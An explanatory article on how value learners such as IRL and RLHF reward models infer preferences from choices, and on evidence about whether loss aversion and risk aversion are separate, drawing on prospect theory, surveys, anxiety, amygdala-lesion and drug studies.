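# Learning human preferences from choices when loss aversion and risk aversion conflict

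## What does a machine assume when it learns preferences from choices?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what people want, usually from the choices they make. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. Nobody has a formula for a good drive home or a helpful answer, but people choose routes home every day, and they can usually tell which of two answers they like better. The program, called a value learner, uses its estimate to make decisions on people's behalf. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips in Google Maps. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

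Choices are only indirect evidence of preferences. Someone who turns down a bet may dislike the uncertainty (risk aversion) or may mind losing more than they enjoy winning (loss aversion). The two attitudes can favour different options. If the refusal is the learner's only data, the cause it infers depends on the model of choice its designers gave it.

### Utility, and utility with noise

That model comes from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the person prefers outcomes with higher numbers. In expected utility theory, when outcomes are uncertain, the person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and takes the option with the largest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents this as a theory of how people should choose, and adds that classical economics often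 uses it as a theory of how they do choose. A value learner needs the theory to describe how people do choose, because its data are real people's choices.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between options like 450 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. Suppose someone has 3,000 in the bank and a utility equal to the square root of their total money. Taking the sure amount leaves them with 3,450, which has a utility of 58.7. The gamble leaves them with either 4,000 (utility 63.2) or 3,000 (utility 54.8), for an average utility of 59.0. Under expected utility theory, this person should therefore gamble, by a small margin.

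Real people are less reliable than that. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students put a cash value on a set of gambles, and repeated six of the gambles in later sessions. The two sets of values correlated at only 0.55 on average. Any model that demanded perfect consistency would break on the first contradictory pair of answers, so value learners add random error. In the noisy-rational model, the probability that a person picks option A over option B is

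P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

where U is the utility (or expected utility) of each option and β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the person picks the better option almost every time. With β = 1 and a utility difference of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 percent. For the gamble above the difference is only 0.27, and the same person would gamble about 57 percent of the time. That is a sensible feature. People do slip more often when two options are nearly as good as each other, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites this property in the model's favour while granting that the model misses much else about human decisions.

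The formula has several names, including Boltzmann rationality and the logit model. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of noisy choice in reinforcement learning. β and the scale of the utility function appear only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving β changes no probability. Choices therefore reveal only that product, and cannot distinguish a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully.

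The choice of curve is also partly a convention. Pitis proves that the exponential form follows from requiring that better options be likelier and that the odds between any two options depend only on the difference in their utilities, regardless of the other options. But the proof applies only to three or more options. With two, any rule in which the probability rises with the utility difference meets both requirements, so they don't single out the logistic curve. With more than two, the second requirement can give silly results. If ten of eleven equally good answers to a question are paraphrases of one another, the model gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 percent and the one distinct answer about 9 percent.

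The more important assumption here is that mistakes have no consistent direction. The better of two options always gets more than half the probability, so over enough choices the errors average out and the true ranking remains. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, choices look random because the person chooses perfectly well but knows things the observer does not, while much machine-learning work assumes that the person prefers to mix their actions. Under either explanation, a habit that pushes a person's choices the same way every time does not count as noise. The learner can only treat the habit as part of the person's utilities or raise the assumed noise level until the habit can't be distinguished from random error.

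### Sequences of actions and pairs of answers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the noisy-rational model to behaviour over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores states and actions, and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. IRL instead starts from behaviour, such as a recording of a driver's steering and braking, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

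Drivers brake because of what may happen later, so the learner cannot compare only the immediate rewards of the available actions. It computes a long-run value for each action by adding the immediate reward to the average of the rewards that may follow, weighted by their probabilities and discounted for delay. Then it assumes that the driver takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × long-run value), and it looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. The averaging step is expected utility again, so the usual IRL learner has no separate parameter for a person's attitude to risk, and the reward function has to account for any caution in the driving.

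Even when a driver fits the model perfectly, the learner cannot identify a single reward function from behaviour alone. Rawat and Rust show that behaviour determines only the differences between long-run values. Many reward functions produce the same differences, so researchers have to add assumptions to choose among them, for instance that they already know the reward of one action in each state.

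A driver who does not fit the model is a worse problem. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, give an example involving procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit whenever she does it, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. The learner must infer how much she values having the task done. She puts it off until the last possible day. A rational agent would do the task at once or never, so after six days of waiting, a learner that assumed rationality plus noise assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate jumped back to about where it had started, because the learner now attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice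 gave extra weight to near-term gains and losses in utility, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

The first learner made both possible errors within nine days. It treated Alice's habit first as a preference and then as noise, which meant discarding what it could have learned from the delay. Her habit concerned time, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

Language models get their preferences from a simpler kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score such that

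P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the noisy-rational formula with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual pick. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher, the penalty is 0.31; if it scores 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is the most common way to train a reward model.

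*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: a single number captures everything that matters about a response, only the difference between two responses' numbers affects the choice, preferences are never circular, and it makes no difference which annotator compares the responses. According to the book, these assumptions often fail in practice, and some of the failures are systematic. Annotators may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that standard practice nevertheless treats β as one fixed measure of how noisy human feedback is overall. A taste for confident answers is then absorbed into either the scores or the noise, as Alice's procrastination was.

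### Risk aversion, loss aversion and the value function

A person is risk averse if they prefer a sure amount to any gamble with the same average, even a gamble that can't lose them money. The saver with the square-root utility, for example, would prefer a sure 500 to the gamble on 1,000 or nothing, which also averages 500, because the sure amount would bring them to a utility of 59.2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 59.0. Within expected utility theory, risk aversion is the same thing as a utility function that flattens as money grows, which is the usual way to model it.

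Loss aversion is different from risk aversion. A loss-averse person gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so they may refuse an even chance of winning or losing $100 even if they don't mind uncertainty itself. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how large a prize would make them accept an even chance of losing a given sum. The median answer was $61 for a possible loss of $25 and $202 for a possible loss of $100.

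Prospect theory, the descriptive theory that Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, gives both attitudes a place in one formula. The version from 1992 is

v(x) = x^ρ for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for losses (x < 0)

Here x is a change from the reference point, the outcome from which the person counts gains and losses. Often that is whatever they have now, but it can also be what they recently had or what they had come to expect. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. Above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains; below 1 the person is loss tolerant, and losses weigh less. The students' median λ was 2.25, with a median ρ of 0.88. On those numbers a gain of 100 is worth 57.5 and a loss of 100 is worth −129.5. (People vary a great deal: Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, put the mean λ at 1.955 over 607 estimates, yet Chapman, Snowberg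 and colleagues (2024) find that around half of the US population is loss tolerant.)

The exponent ρ controls curvature. With an exponent below 1, people are cautious over gains but risk-seeking over losses, so ρ is not simply a measure of risk aversion. For example, a gain of 100 is worth 57.5 and a gain of 200 is worth 105.9, which is less than twice as much. A person therefore prefers a sure gain of 100 to an even chance of 200 or nothing, which is worth only 53.0. With losses, the person prefers to gamble, because a sure loss of 100 is worth −129.5 and an even chance of losing 200 is worth −119.1.

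These calculations leave out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that replaces each probability with a decision weight. Using the median estimates for the students, a 1 percent chance of a gain counts as about 5.5 percent and a 50 percent chance as about 42 percent.

### Two meanings of "one utility function"

A value learner can fit one utility function to a person who has both loss aversion and risk aversion, since v is also one function. But it matters whether that function depends on where the person ends up or on how far the person has moved from a reference point, because the difference can be enough to reverse a choice.

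In the earlier choice between a sure 450 and an even chance of 1,000, applying the square root to total money gave the gamble a value of 59.0 and the sure 450 a value of 58.7. Applying the same square root to the change alone gives the gamble a value of 15.8 and the sure 450 a value of 21.2. At β = 1, a person who thinks in totals gambles 57 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for a person who thinks in changes.

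A function of total wealth alone cannot represent loss aversion. Someone who ends the day with 3,450 has gained if they began with 3,000 and lost if they began with 4,000, but the function must give both outcomes the same value. A function curved sharply enough can produce a refusal of any particular bet, but the curve represents how much the person values money at different levels of wealth, so it also affects predictions about bets in which nobody can lose anything.

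Tversky and Kahneman tested this almost directly. They asked students to compare two gambles, each with even chances. One paid −$20 or $50, and the other paid −$50 or an amount that the students chose to make the gambles equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so the students wanted $62 more of possible gain to make up for $30 more of possible loss. In another version, $70 was added to the fixed amounts, so that one gamble paid $50 or $120 and the other paid $20 or an amount to fill in. Being $70 richer hardly changes anyone's total wealth, so a person who thinks in totals should give an answer close to $182. The median was $149, which means that when neither gamble involved a loss, $29 more on the higher payoff made up for $30 less on the lower one. The sample was small and the students received a flat fee, but the gap is large, and it fits Kahneman and Tversky's (1984) remark that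 people do not normally think of small outcomes as states of wealth.

Most value learners work with final outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assigns rewards to states or actions, and reward models assign scores to responses, but neither normally records what the person was comparing them to. One exception is *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017), which built an IRL learner around a prospect-theory value function with a reference point and tested it on a standard grid-world task and a model of ride-sharing passengers facing price changes. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not perfectly rational.

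If two attitudes shape a person's choices, one toward spread in the outcomes and one toward losses, a standard learner will still return a single function of outcomes and a single level of noise. It is unclear what that function and noise level measure.

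## When do loss aversion and risk aversion favour different choices?

Loss aversion and risk aversion usually favour the same choice. If a gamble's outcomes spread further apart while its average stays the same, its worst outcome gets worse and eventually becomes a loss. A person who dislikes spread and a person who dislikes losses will then both turn down the wider gamble. They disagree when nearly all of the wider gamble's spread is among its gains.

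Gamble C is a coin flip between winning $14 and losing $4. Gamble D is a 10 percent chance of winning $50, and otherwise nothing. Both pay $5 on average. C always ends up $9 away from that average, so its standard deviation is 9. D ends up $45 above the average one time in ten and $5 below it the other nine times, which gives a standard deviation of 15. Someone who judges gambles only by their average and their spread therefore takes C. But only C can lose money, so someone who minds losses enough takes D.

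The prospect-theory value function shows how much is enough. With ρ = 0.7, and leaving out probability weighting, winning $14 is worth 6.34, losing $4 is worth −2.64 times λ, and winning $50 is worth 15.46. So

value of C = 0.5 × 6.34 − 0.5 × λ × 2.64

value of D = 0.1 × 15.46 = 1.55

This person prefers C at λ = 1, where it is worth 1.85, but prefers D at λ = 2, where C is worth only 0.53. The preference switches at a λ of about 1.23, far below the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for the students in their study. Loss aversion has led this person to choose D, the gamble with the larger spread, and a learner given only that choice could easily infer that the person likes risk.

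Changing the exponent ρ does not make such a person choose C. A lower ρ shrinks the value of D's $50 prize, but it also brings the values of C's $14 and $4 closer together. No value of ρ makes C the preferred choice once λ exceeds about 1.23, and ρ = 0.7 is already close to the best case for C.

The example depends on D's lopsided odds. An even-chance gamble that averages $5 pays $5 plus or minus some amount, and it can lose money only if that amount is more than $5. The gambles that can lose are therefore always more spread out than the ones that can't, so the two attitudes never conflict. But lopsided odds make probability weighting matter. On the median estimates for Tversky and Kahneman's students, a 10 percent chance of a gain counts as about 19 percent. That raises D's value to 2.88 and lowers C's to 1.47 even at λ = 1, so a person with no loss aversion might take D because they overweight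 the long shot.

Need is another possible reason. *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2022) describes risk-sensitivity theory, which biologists developed to explain how animals forage. According to the theory, an animal should gamble on a bigger meal if the safe one is too small to keep it from starving. The paper also gives a human example: someone who needs €10,000 for urgent medical treatment would probably prefer a 10 percent chance of getting it to a certain €2,000. Someone who needs $50 by tonight similarly has a reason to take D.

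### Gains only, losses only, and both

When a gamble has only gains, λ has no effect and the choice depends on ρ. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems, which Lejarraga and Hertwig revisit, 95 people chose between 3,000 for sure and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, yet 80 percent took the sure amount. An exponent of 0.7 narrowly produces that choice, since the sure 3,000 is then worth 271.6 and the gamble 265.8.

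The experimenters also turned the amounts into losses. Given a choice between losing 3,000 for sure and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent chose the gamble. The value function now gives −271.6λ for the sure loss and −265.8λ for the gamble. Since λ multiplies both values, the gamble is better whatever a person's λ is. As Brown and colleagues note, researchers therefore need mixed gambles, with both a possible gain and a possible loss, to measure loss aversion.

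On this value function, people gamble to escape a sure loss because of the curvature, not because of loss aversion. Loss aversion has also been used to explain several other phenomena, including the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and holding on to shares that have fallen. The usual account of that effect may rest on a similar confusion. Suppose a share is $5 below its purchase price, and holding it brings an even chance of ending $15 down or $5 up. With λ = 2 and no curvature (ρ = 1), selling is worth −10 and holding is worth −12.5, so loss aversion is a reason to sell.

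In the noisy-rational model, λ affects choices between losses only by making them more consistent, because it multiplies the difference in value between the options, as β does. Suppose the choice is between a sure loss of $5 and an even chance of losing $10, with ρ = 0.7 and β = 1. A person with λ = 1 gambles 64 percent of the time, and a more loss-averse person with λ = 2 gambles 76 percent of the time.

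Both parameters matter in mixed gambles. Faced with an even chance of gaining g or losing l, and the option of refusing, a person accepts if

λ < (g / l)^ρ

If the gain and the loss are the same size, the right-hand side is 1 whatever the exponent, so the person refuses when λ is above 1 and accepts when it is below 1. If the gain is larger, a person can be somewhat loss averse and still accept. For example, with an exponent of 0.7, a person offered a gain of $20 against a loss of $10 accepts when λ is below 1.62.

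When ρ = 1, the value of any gamble is its average minus (λ − 1) times its expected loss. C's expected loss is $2 (half of $4), so at λ = 2 C is worth 5 − 2 = 3. D has no possible loss, so it is worth 5, the same as a sure $5. Loss aversion alone can therefore make a person prefer the wider of two gambles, but as long as the reference point stays fixed, it never makes anyone prefer a gamble to its own average. At best the person is indifferent, as with D and the sure $5. Adding curvature makes the person prefer the sure $5. At ρ = 0.7 and λ = 2 it is worth 3.09, twice as much as D, so people who take D over C because of loss aversion would take the sure money over both.

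Some of the confusion comes from the word "loss". Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that losses hurt more than equal gains please even in expected utility theory, because the utility function flattens as money grows. For someone with €1,000 and a square-root utility, gaining €100 adds 1.54 units and losing €100 takes away 1.62. That person refuses an even bet of €100 without being loss averse in prospect theory's sense. The loss outweighs the gain by only 5 percent, though, and the difference shrinks as the person gets richer. For someone with just €100, losing it all hurts 2.4 times as much as gaining another €100 helps. A utility function that curves over total wealth can therefore look a lot like loss aversion when a bet puts most of a person's money at stake, but it explains very little about a bet of a few dollars.

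### When the reference point moves

The calculations above measure gains and losses from zero, but a person's expectations can move the reference point. Suppose someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 0.7 expects $5 before choosing between C and D. Relative to $5, C is an even chance of gaining or losing $9, and D is a 10 percent chance of gaining $45 and a 90 percent chance of losing $5. C is now worth −2.33 and D is worth −4.12, so the person chooses C, although they chose D when counting from zero with the same λ and ρ. D was attractive mainly because it carried no chance of a loss, and it now carries a 90 percent chance of one.

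### How Americans chose

C and D illustrate the conflict but don't show how common it is. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, because they measured both attitudes in the same people with real payments. The polling company YouGov ran their main survey in early 2020 with 1,000 adults selected to represent the US population. The team later gave a very similar survey to 437 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates. They used only even-chance gambles, partly to keep probability weighting out of the results. They also asked 87 researchers, mostly economists, to predict what people would do.

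| Choice | Average gain from gambling | US sample who gambled | Students who gambled | Experts' prediction for US sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for +$10 or −$12, or nothing | −$1.00 | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| Coin flip for $15 or $0, or a sure $5.90 | +$1.60 | 39% | 49% | 56% |

Most of the US sample took a bet that costs a dollar on average, and most turned down a bet that earns $1.60 more on average than the alternative. Neither a general fondness for gambling nor a general dislike of it can explain both choices.

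The value function can predict that a person accepts the mixed gamble but takes the sure money in the other choice, if λ is below 1. Suppose λ = 0.8 and the exponent ρ = 0.7. In the mixed gamble, winning $10 is worth 5.01 and losing $12 is worth −0.8 × 5.69 = −4.56, so the coin flip is worth about 0.23 and the person accepts it. In the other choice, the 50% chance of $15 is worth 3.33 and the sure $5.90 is worth 3.46, so the person takes the sure money. This second result doesn't depend on λ and holds for any ρ below about 0.74.

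The two majorities guarantee only that at least 21 percent of people made both choices. But Chapman and colleagues also estimated λ and ρ for each person from 20 choices, which a program selected based on the person's earlier answers. By those estimates, 57 percent of the US sample were loss tolerant and 90 percent were risk averse (their exponent was below 1). Of the loss-tolerant people, 89 percent were risk averse, so about half of the sample were both risk averse over gains and relatively indifferent to losses.

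Some of them cared very little about losses. Almost 40 percent accepted at least one even-chance gamble in which the possible loss was more than twice the possible gain. In a separate part of the survey, 22 percent preferred an even chance of losing $10 or winning $4 to keeping what they had. With an exponent of 0.7, that preference requires a λ below 0.53.

Participants' choices suggest that they counted gains and losses from the $15 in points that the researchers gave them before the 20 questions, even though they weren't risking their own money. Any losses came out of that $15, so every outcome would have been a gain if participants had counted from zero. Chapman and colleagues tested a model that assumed participants counted from zero, and it correctly predicted 59 percent of choices, compared with 74 percent for the model that assumed they counted from $15. On a shorter set of 10 questions,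 the figures were 54 percent and 91 percent.

Other reference points are harder to rule out. For 39 percent of participants in the 20-question set, a model that measured gains and losses from the sure amount in each question predicted more choices than the main model did. Still, when the researchers used the best-fitting reference point for each person, roughly 45 to 65 percent came out loss tolerant. Allowing separate exponents for gains and losses raised the loss-tolerant share from 57 to 68 percent, although λ then measures only the kink at the reference point, because the difference between the exponents accounts for the rest of the difference between gains and losses. Among participants who passed every attention check, 53 percent were loss tolerant.

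People who scored higher on a short test of reasoning were more loss averse (a correlation of 0.20) but less risk averse (−0.30). The lowest-scoring third took 60 percent of the mixed gambles that lose money on average, compared with 35 percent for the highest-scoring third. If λ and ρ both measured a single dislike of risk, they should have shifted in the same direction with test scores.

λ predicted what people did outside the survey, too. More loss-tolerant people had gambled more recently, and those with at least $1,000 in financial assets kept more of them in shares. They had also suffered more financial shocks, such as unemployment, over the previous year. Risk aversion predicted hardly any of this. The survey can't tell whether loss tolerance leads people into losses or whether people who keep losing money get used to it. In either case λ seems to capture something about people that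 their caution over gains does not.

### Why most studies find more loss aversion

These results seem hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Its estimates come from 150 articles dated from 1992 to 2017. In the working-paper version, about 94 percent of the estimates were above 1.

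A mean λ near 2 is compatible with widespread loss tolerance, because λ can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. If five people have λ values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 2.5 and 5, their mean is 1.98, but three of them are loss tolerant. Real data are somewhat skewed in this way. In the 85 cases where a study reported both the mean and the median of its participants' λ, Brown and colleagues found that the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. But a median of 1.71 still implies that most people in a typical study were loss averse, so skew explains only part of the gap.

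Who takes part seems to explain more. About half of the studies in the meta-analysis recruited from universities. When Chapman and colleagues gave their own questions to students, 32 percent were loss tolerant, compared with an average of 33 percent across eleven earlier studies that reported individual results. Among the people in the US sample who most resembled students, those under 35 with a college education, the figure was 31 percent. The method therefore reproduces the usual finding when the participants are students or people like them. The experts predicted that 31 percent of students would take the +$10 or −$12 flip, and 28 percent did. But they wrongly assumed that everyone else would behave the same way. Only 10 percent of the experts said they would take the flip themselves.

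One difficulty with this explanation is that studies of the general population in the meta-analysis report a higher λ than studies of students, the opposite of what Chapman and colleagues found. They reply that many earlier studies used questions that could not reveal loss tolerance. For example, one general-population study with a median λ of 2.38 offered 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average. By the acceptance rule above, people with a λ of 0.5 and people with a λ of exactly 1 would both accept any even-chance gamble whose gain is at least as large as its loss. Only a gamble with a larger loss than gain, such as an even chance of +$10 or −$12, can distinguish them.

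Loss aversion also depends on the range of amounts on offer. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe experiments in which people were loss averse when gains ran up to $40 and losses only up to $20, but not when gains and losses covered the same range. The effect is small, but it has held up in repeated tests. In a review they cite, only four of 24 studies that used bets with equal gains and losses found loss-averse choices.

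Researchers may also have been slower to publish low estimates. Chapman and colleagues found that some studies mentioned high rates of loss tolerance only in footnotes or without comment. Brown and colleagues found weak signs of this kind of bias. Unpublished papers reported a λ about 0.27 lower than published ones. This difference could be due to chance, and adjusting for it would still leave the average around 1.7. An earlier reanalysis of raw data from 17 articles on mixed gambles gave a lower λ of 1.31.

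A λ of about 2 therefore seems a fair description of the people and questions that researchers have usually studied, but a poor guess about any particular person. Someone at the meta-analytic mean chooses D over C. But in Chapman and colleagues' US sample, only about a third of people had a λ above 1.23, the level above which people choose D whatever their exponent. Most of the others could choose either option, depending on their curvature. For the loss-tolerant people among them, the conflict is more likely to appear in bets like +$10 or −$12, which are less appealing to someone who dislikes spread but which a λ of 0.8 is low enough to make attractive.

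## Are loss aversion and risk aversion produced by separate mechanisms?

The value function has separate parameters for loss aversion (λ) and risk aversion (ρ), but it describes choices, not the mechanisms that produce them. Researchers who call the two attitudes separate may mean one of three things. They may mean that a model needs both parameters to predict choices, which they can test by removing one and measuring how much worse the predictions get. They may mean that the attitudes vary independently across people, so that knowing a person's λ doesn't help predict their ρ. They can test this by estimating both parameters in many people. Or they may mean that different brain processes produce the two attitudes. The best evidence for that would be one intervention that changes only λ and another that changes only ρ.

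All of these tests need some gambles that cannot lose money. Suppose someone has no special dislike of losses and values each gamble at its average minus a third of its standard deviation. An even chance of gaining g or losing l has an average of (g − l)/2 and a standard deviation of (g + l)/2, so its value to this person is

(g − l)/2 − (1/3) × (g + l)/2 = g/3 − 2l/3

If a person dislikes spread and gives the worse outcome of an even-chance gamble twice the weight of the better one, then in a gamble between a gain and a loss, the loss counts exactly twice as much as the gain. Researchers who offered only even-chance mixed gambles could not distinguish this person from someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and doesn't mind spread. An even chance of $10 or nothing would reveal the difference, because the person who dislikes spread would value it at $3.33 and the loss-averse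 person would value it at $5.

### Anxiety

Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, used both types of gamble for this reason. In their study, 25 unmedicated people with generalised anxiety disorder and 23 healthy people each made 296 choices. In 196 of these, participants could accept or refuse an even-chance mixed gamble. In the other 100, they chose between a sure gain and an even chance of a larger one.

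A model with both risk aversion (ρ) and loss aversion (λ) correctly predicted 78.9 percent of choices. Removing ρ lowered accuracy to 70.8 percent, and removing λ instead lowered it to 60.2 percent. The full model still performed better after a penalty for its extra parameter, so a model almost certainly needs both.

Charpentier and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.107 between loss aversion and risk aversion across their 48 participants, which they take as a sign of distinct processes. But with so few people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.18 and 0.38. The much larger survey by Chapman and colleagues is better evidence of independence, since its loss-tolerant respondents were about as likely to be risk averse as everyone else. Even a correlation of zero would not show that there are two processes, because a single process can have two settings that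 vary independently.

The comparison between the groups is more informative. Anxious participants had an average ρ of 0.564, compared with 0.875 for healthy ones. At those averages, an even chance of £10 or nothing is worth a sure £2.93 to an anxious person and £4.53 to a healthy one. Average λ was almost the same in both groups, at 2.01 and 2.07. The researchers had expected anxiety to increase both risk aversion and loss aversion. Their Bayesian analysis only modestly favoured a difference in risk aversion (by about 3.3 to 1) and no difference in loss aversion (by about 3.4 to 1).

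Anxious people did seem warier of mixed gambles. In a practice round, they were undecided about gambles worth £5.06 on average, compared with £3.74 for healthy people, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. In the model, the extra wariness comes from curvature. Under the acceptance rule for mixed gambles, someone with λ = 2 needs a gain at least 2.2 times the loss when ρ is 0.875, and 3.4 times the loss when ρ is 0.564. A learner that assumed ρ = 1 would treat those ratios as values of λ and infer that anxious people are far more loss averse than others.

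It is less clear that the anxious group's low ρ reflects curvature. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that anxious people may overestimate the chance of the worse outcome. Someone with ρ = 1 who treated a 50 percent chance of winning as 29 percent would also value the £10 gamble at about £2.93. Thirteen of the 25 anxious participants also had a current major depressive episode, so the results can't be attributed to anxiety alone.

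### Damage to the amygdala

The amygdala is involved in fear and in learning about threats. In *Amygdala Damage Eliminates Monetary Loss Aversion*, De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010) asked two people with amygdala damage on both sides of the brain to accept or reject 256 mixed gambles. Their λ values were 0.76 and 1.06, while the averages for matched controls were 1.52 and 1.76. If ρ = 1, the patient with a λ of 0.76 would accept an even chance of winning $8 or losing $10. To risk the same $10 loss, controls with the average λ values would need a possible win of at least about $15 or $18, respectively. But the patients disliked variance as much as the controls did, and they were just as cautious when choosing between gains.

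We would expect this pattern if the amygdala contributes to loss aversion and something else produces risk aversion. The result on gains matters most because it rules out the possibility that the patients had stopped caring how widely outcomes varied. De Martino and colleagues tentatively concluded that the two attitudes are partly separable.

However, the study had only two patients, and many people with a healthy amygdala have a λ below 1. At the rates Chapman and colleagues found, two people picked at random would both be loss tolerant about a third of the time in the US sample and about a tenth of the time among the students. The patients' own controls were more loss averse than the US sample, so the odds of a coincidence may be lower, but they aren't negligible. *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion* (Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, 2019) cites the study as evidence that amygdala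 damage eliminates loss aversion, which is a strong claim to base on two patients.

Evidence from a second pair of patients complicates the answer. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) studied 34-year-old twin sisters with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare congenital condition that had damaged the whole amygdala on both sides. In a typical trial, participants started with €50 and chose between a sure amount and a 20 percent chance of keeping all of it. The researchers described the sure option as keeping €10 or as losing €40. Healthy controls gambled about 23 percent more often when the description mentioned losing. The twins gambled 15 and 18 percent more often, well within the normal range.

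People without loss aversion can still be influenced by the word "lose", because the framing effect requires only a curved value function. Curvature makes people cautious over gains and willing to gamble to escape a sure loss, whatever their degree of loss aversion (λ). Patients who had lost their loss aversion but whose value functions were still curved would therefore still show the framing effect, as the twins did.

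However, the twins gambled more than the controls under both descriptions, which fits less well with separate mechanisms. Talmi and colleagues estimate that 92 to 94 percent of healthy people would gamble less than the twins did, although the difference was not statistically significant. A low λ could explain the extra gambling among gains only if the twins compared the gamble with the sure €10, because ending up with nothing would then count as a loss. In an earlier study that Talmi and colleagues discuss, patients with wider damage that included the amygdala took more risks than controls when choosing between gains, but not between losses. If the amygdala affects caution over gains as well, it is not a mechanism for loss aversion alone.

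The disease also begins early in life, so other parts of the brain may have taken over some of the amygdala's functions. This could hide an effect that damage in adulthood would produce.

### Reappraisal and drugs

Researchers can't assign brain damage at random, but they can change how healthy people think about a gamble. Sokol-Hessner, Hsu and colleagues tested this with 30 young adults in *Thinking Like a Trader Selectively Reduces Individuals' Loss Aversion* (2009). When participants thought like traders, their loss aversion (λ) fell, and so did their bodily arousal in response to losses. Sokol-Hessner, Camerer and Phelps (2013) later found that people who reduced their loss aversion also had weaker amygdala responses to losses.

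These results fit an emotional account of λ, but they could also arise because traders make many bets and care about the total. Someone with λ = 2 and ρ = 1 would refuse a single bet with an even chance of winning $16 or losing $10, because its value is 8 − 10 = −2. Two such bets together have a 25 percent chance of winning $32, a 50 percent chance of winning $6 and a 25 percent chance of losing $20. Their combined value is 8 + 3 − 10 = 1, so the same person would accept them. A researcher who fitted the model one bet at a time would conclude that λ had dropped below 1.6, even though the person weighed losses as heavily as before and had only started to evaluate the bets together.

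Drug studies avoid this difficulty because participants aren't told how to think. Propranolol is a beta-blocker, which dampens the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, two chemicals that make a frightened person's heart race. In *Determinants of Propranolol's Selective Effect on Loss Aversion*, Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers propranolol on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which was which. The drug reduced λ without changing risk attitudes or the consistency of choices. The size of the reduction depended on a person's initial loss aversion and on their body mass index, which affects how strong a given dose is.

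The selective effect is what we would expect if the mechanisms were separate, but it is fragile. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024), a review of 17 drug studies, points out that propranolol had no effect on loss aversion in the group as a whole. The effect appeared only in a follow-up analysis of dose. One other study in the review found that propranolol made people less sensitive to the size of possible losses, so the review calls the evidence tentative.

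Based on findings like these, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge propose that noradrenaline carries information about losses from the amygdala to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. The striatum combines this with information about possible gains, which dopamine carries. Brain scans offer some independent support, suggesting that people whose noradrenaline stays longer between cells are more loss averse. But the theory also predicts that extra noradrenaline should make people more loss averse, and yohimbine, which raises noradrenaline, had no effect on loss aversion by itself in either of the studies that tested it in Sarmiento and colleagues' review.

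Two studies in the same review come close to the ideal pair of interventions. In one, 20 mg of yohimbine together with 20 mg of hydrocortisone, a synthetic form of the stress hormone cortisol, reduced loss aversion but did not change how much risk people took for gains. In the other, 10 mg of hydrocortisone, with or without yohimbine, made people more cautious over gains but did not change their loss aversion. The comparison is less convincing because the doses differed, both studies tested only men, and other researchers got different results. Several found that hydrocortisone and similar drugs made people take more risks, perhaps because they waited longer after giving the dose.

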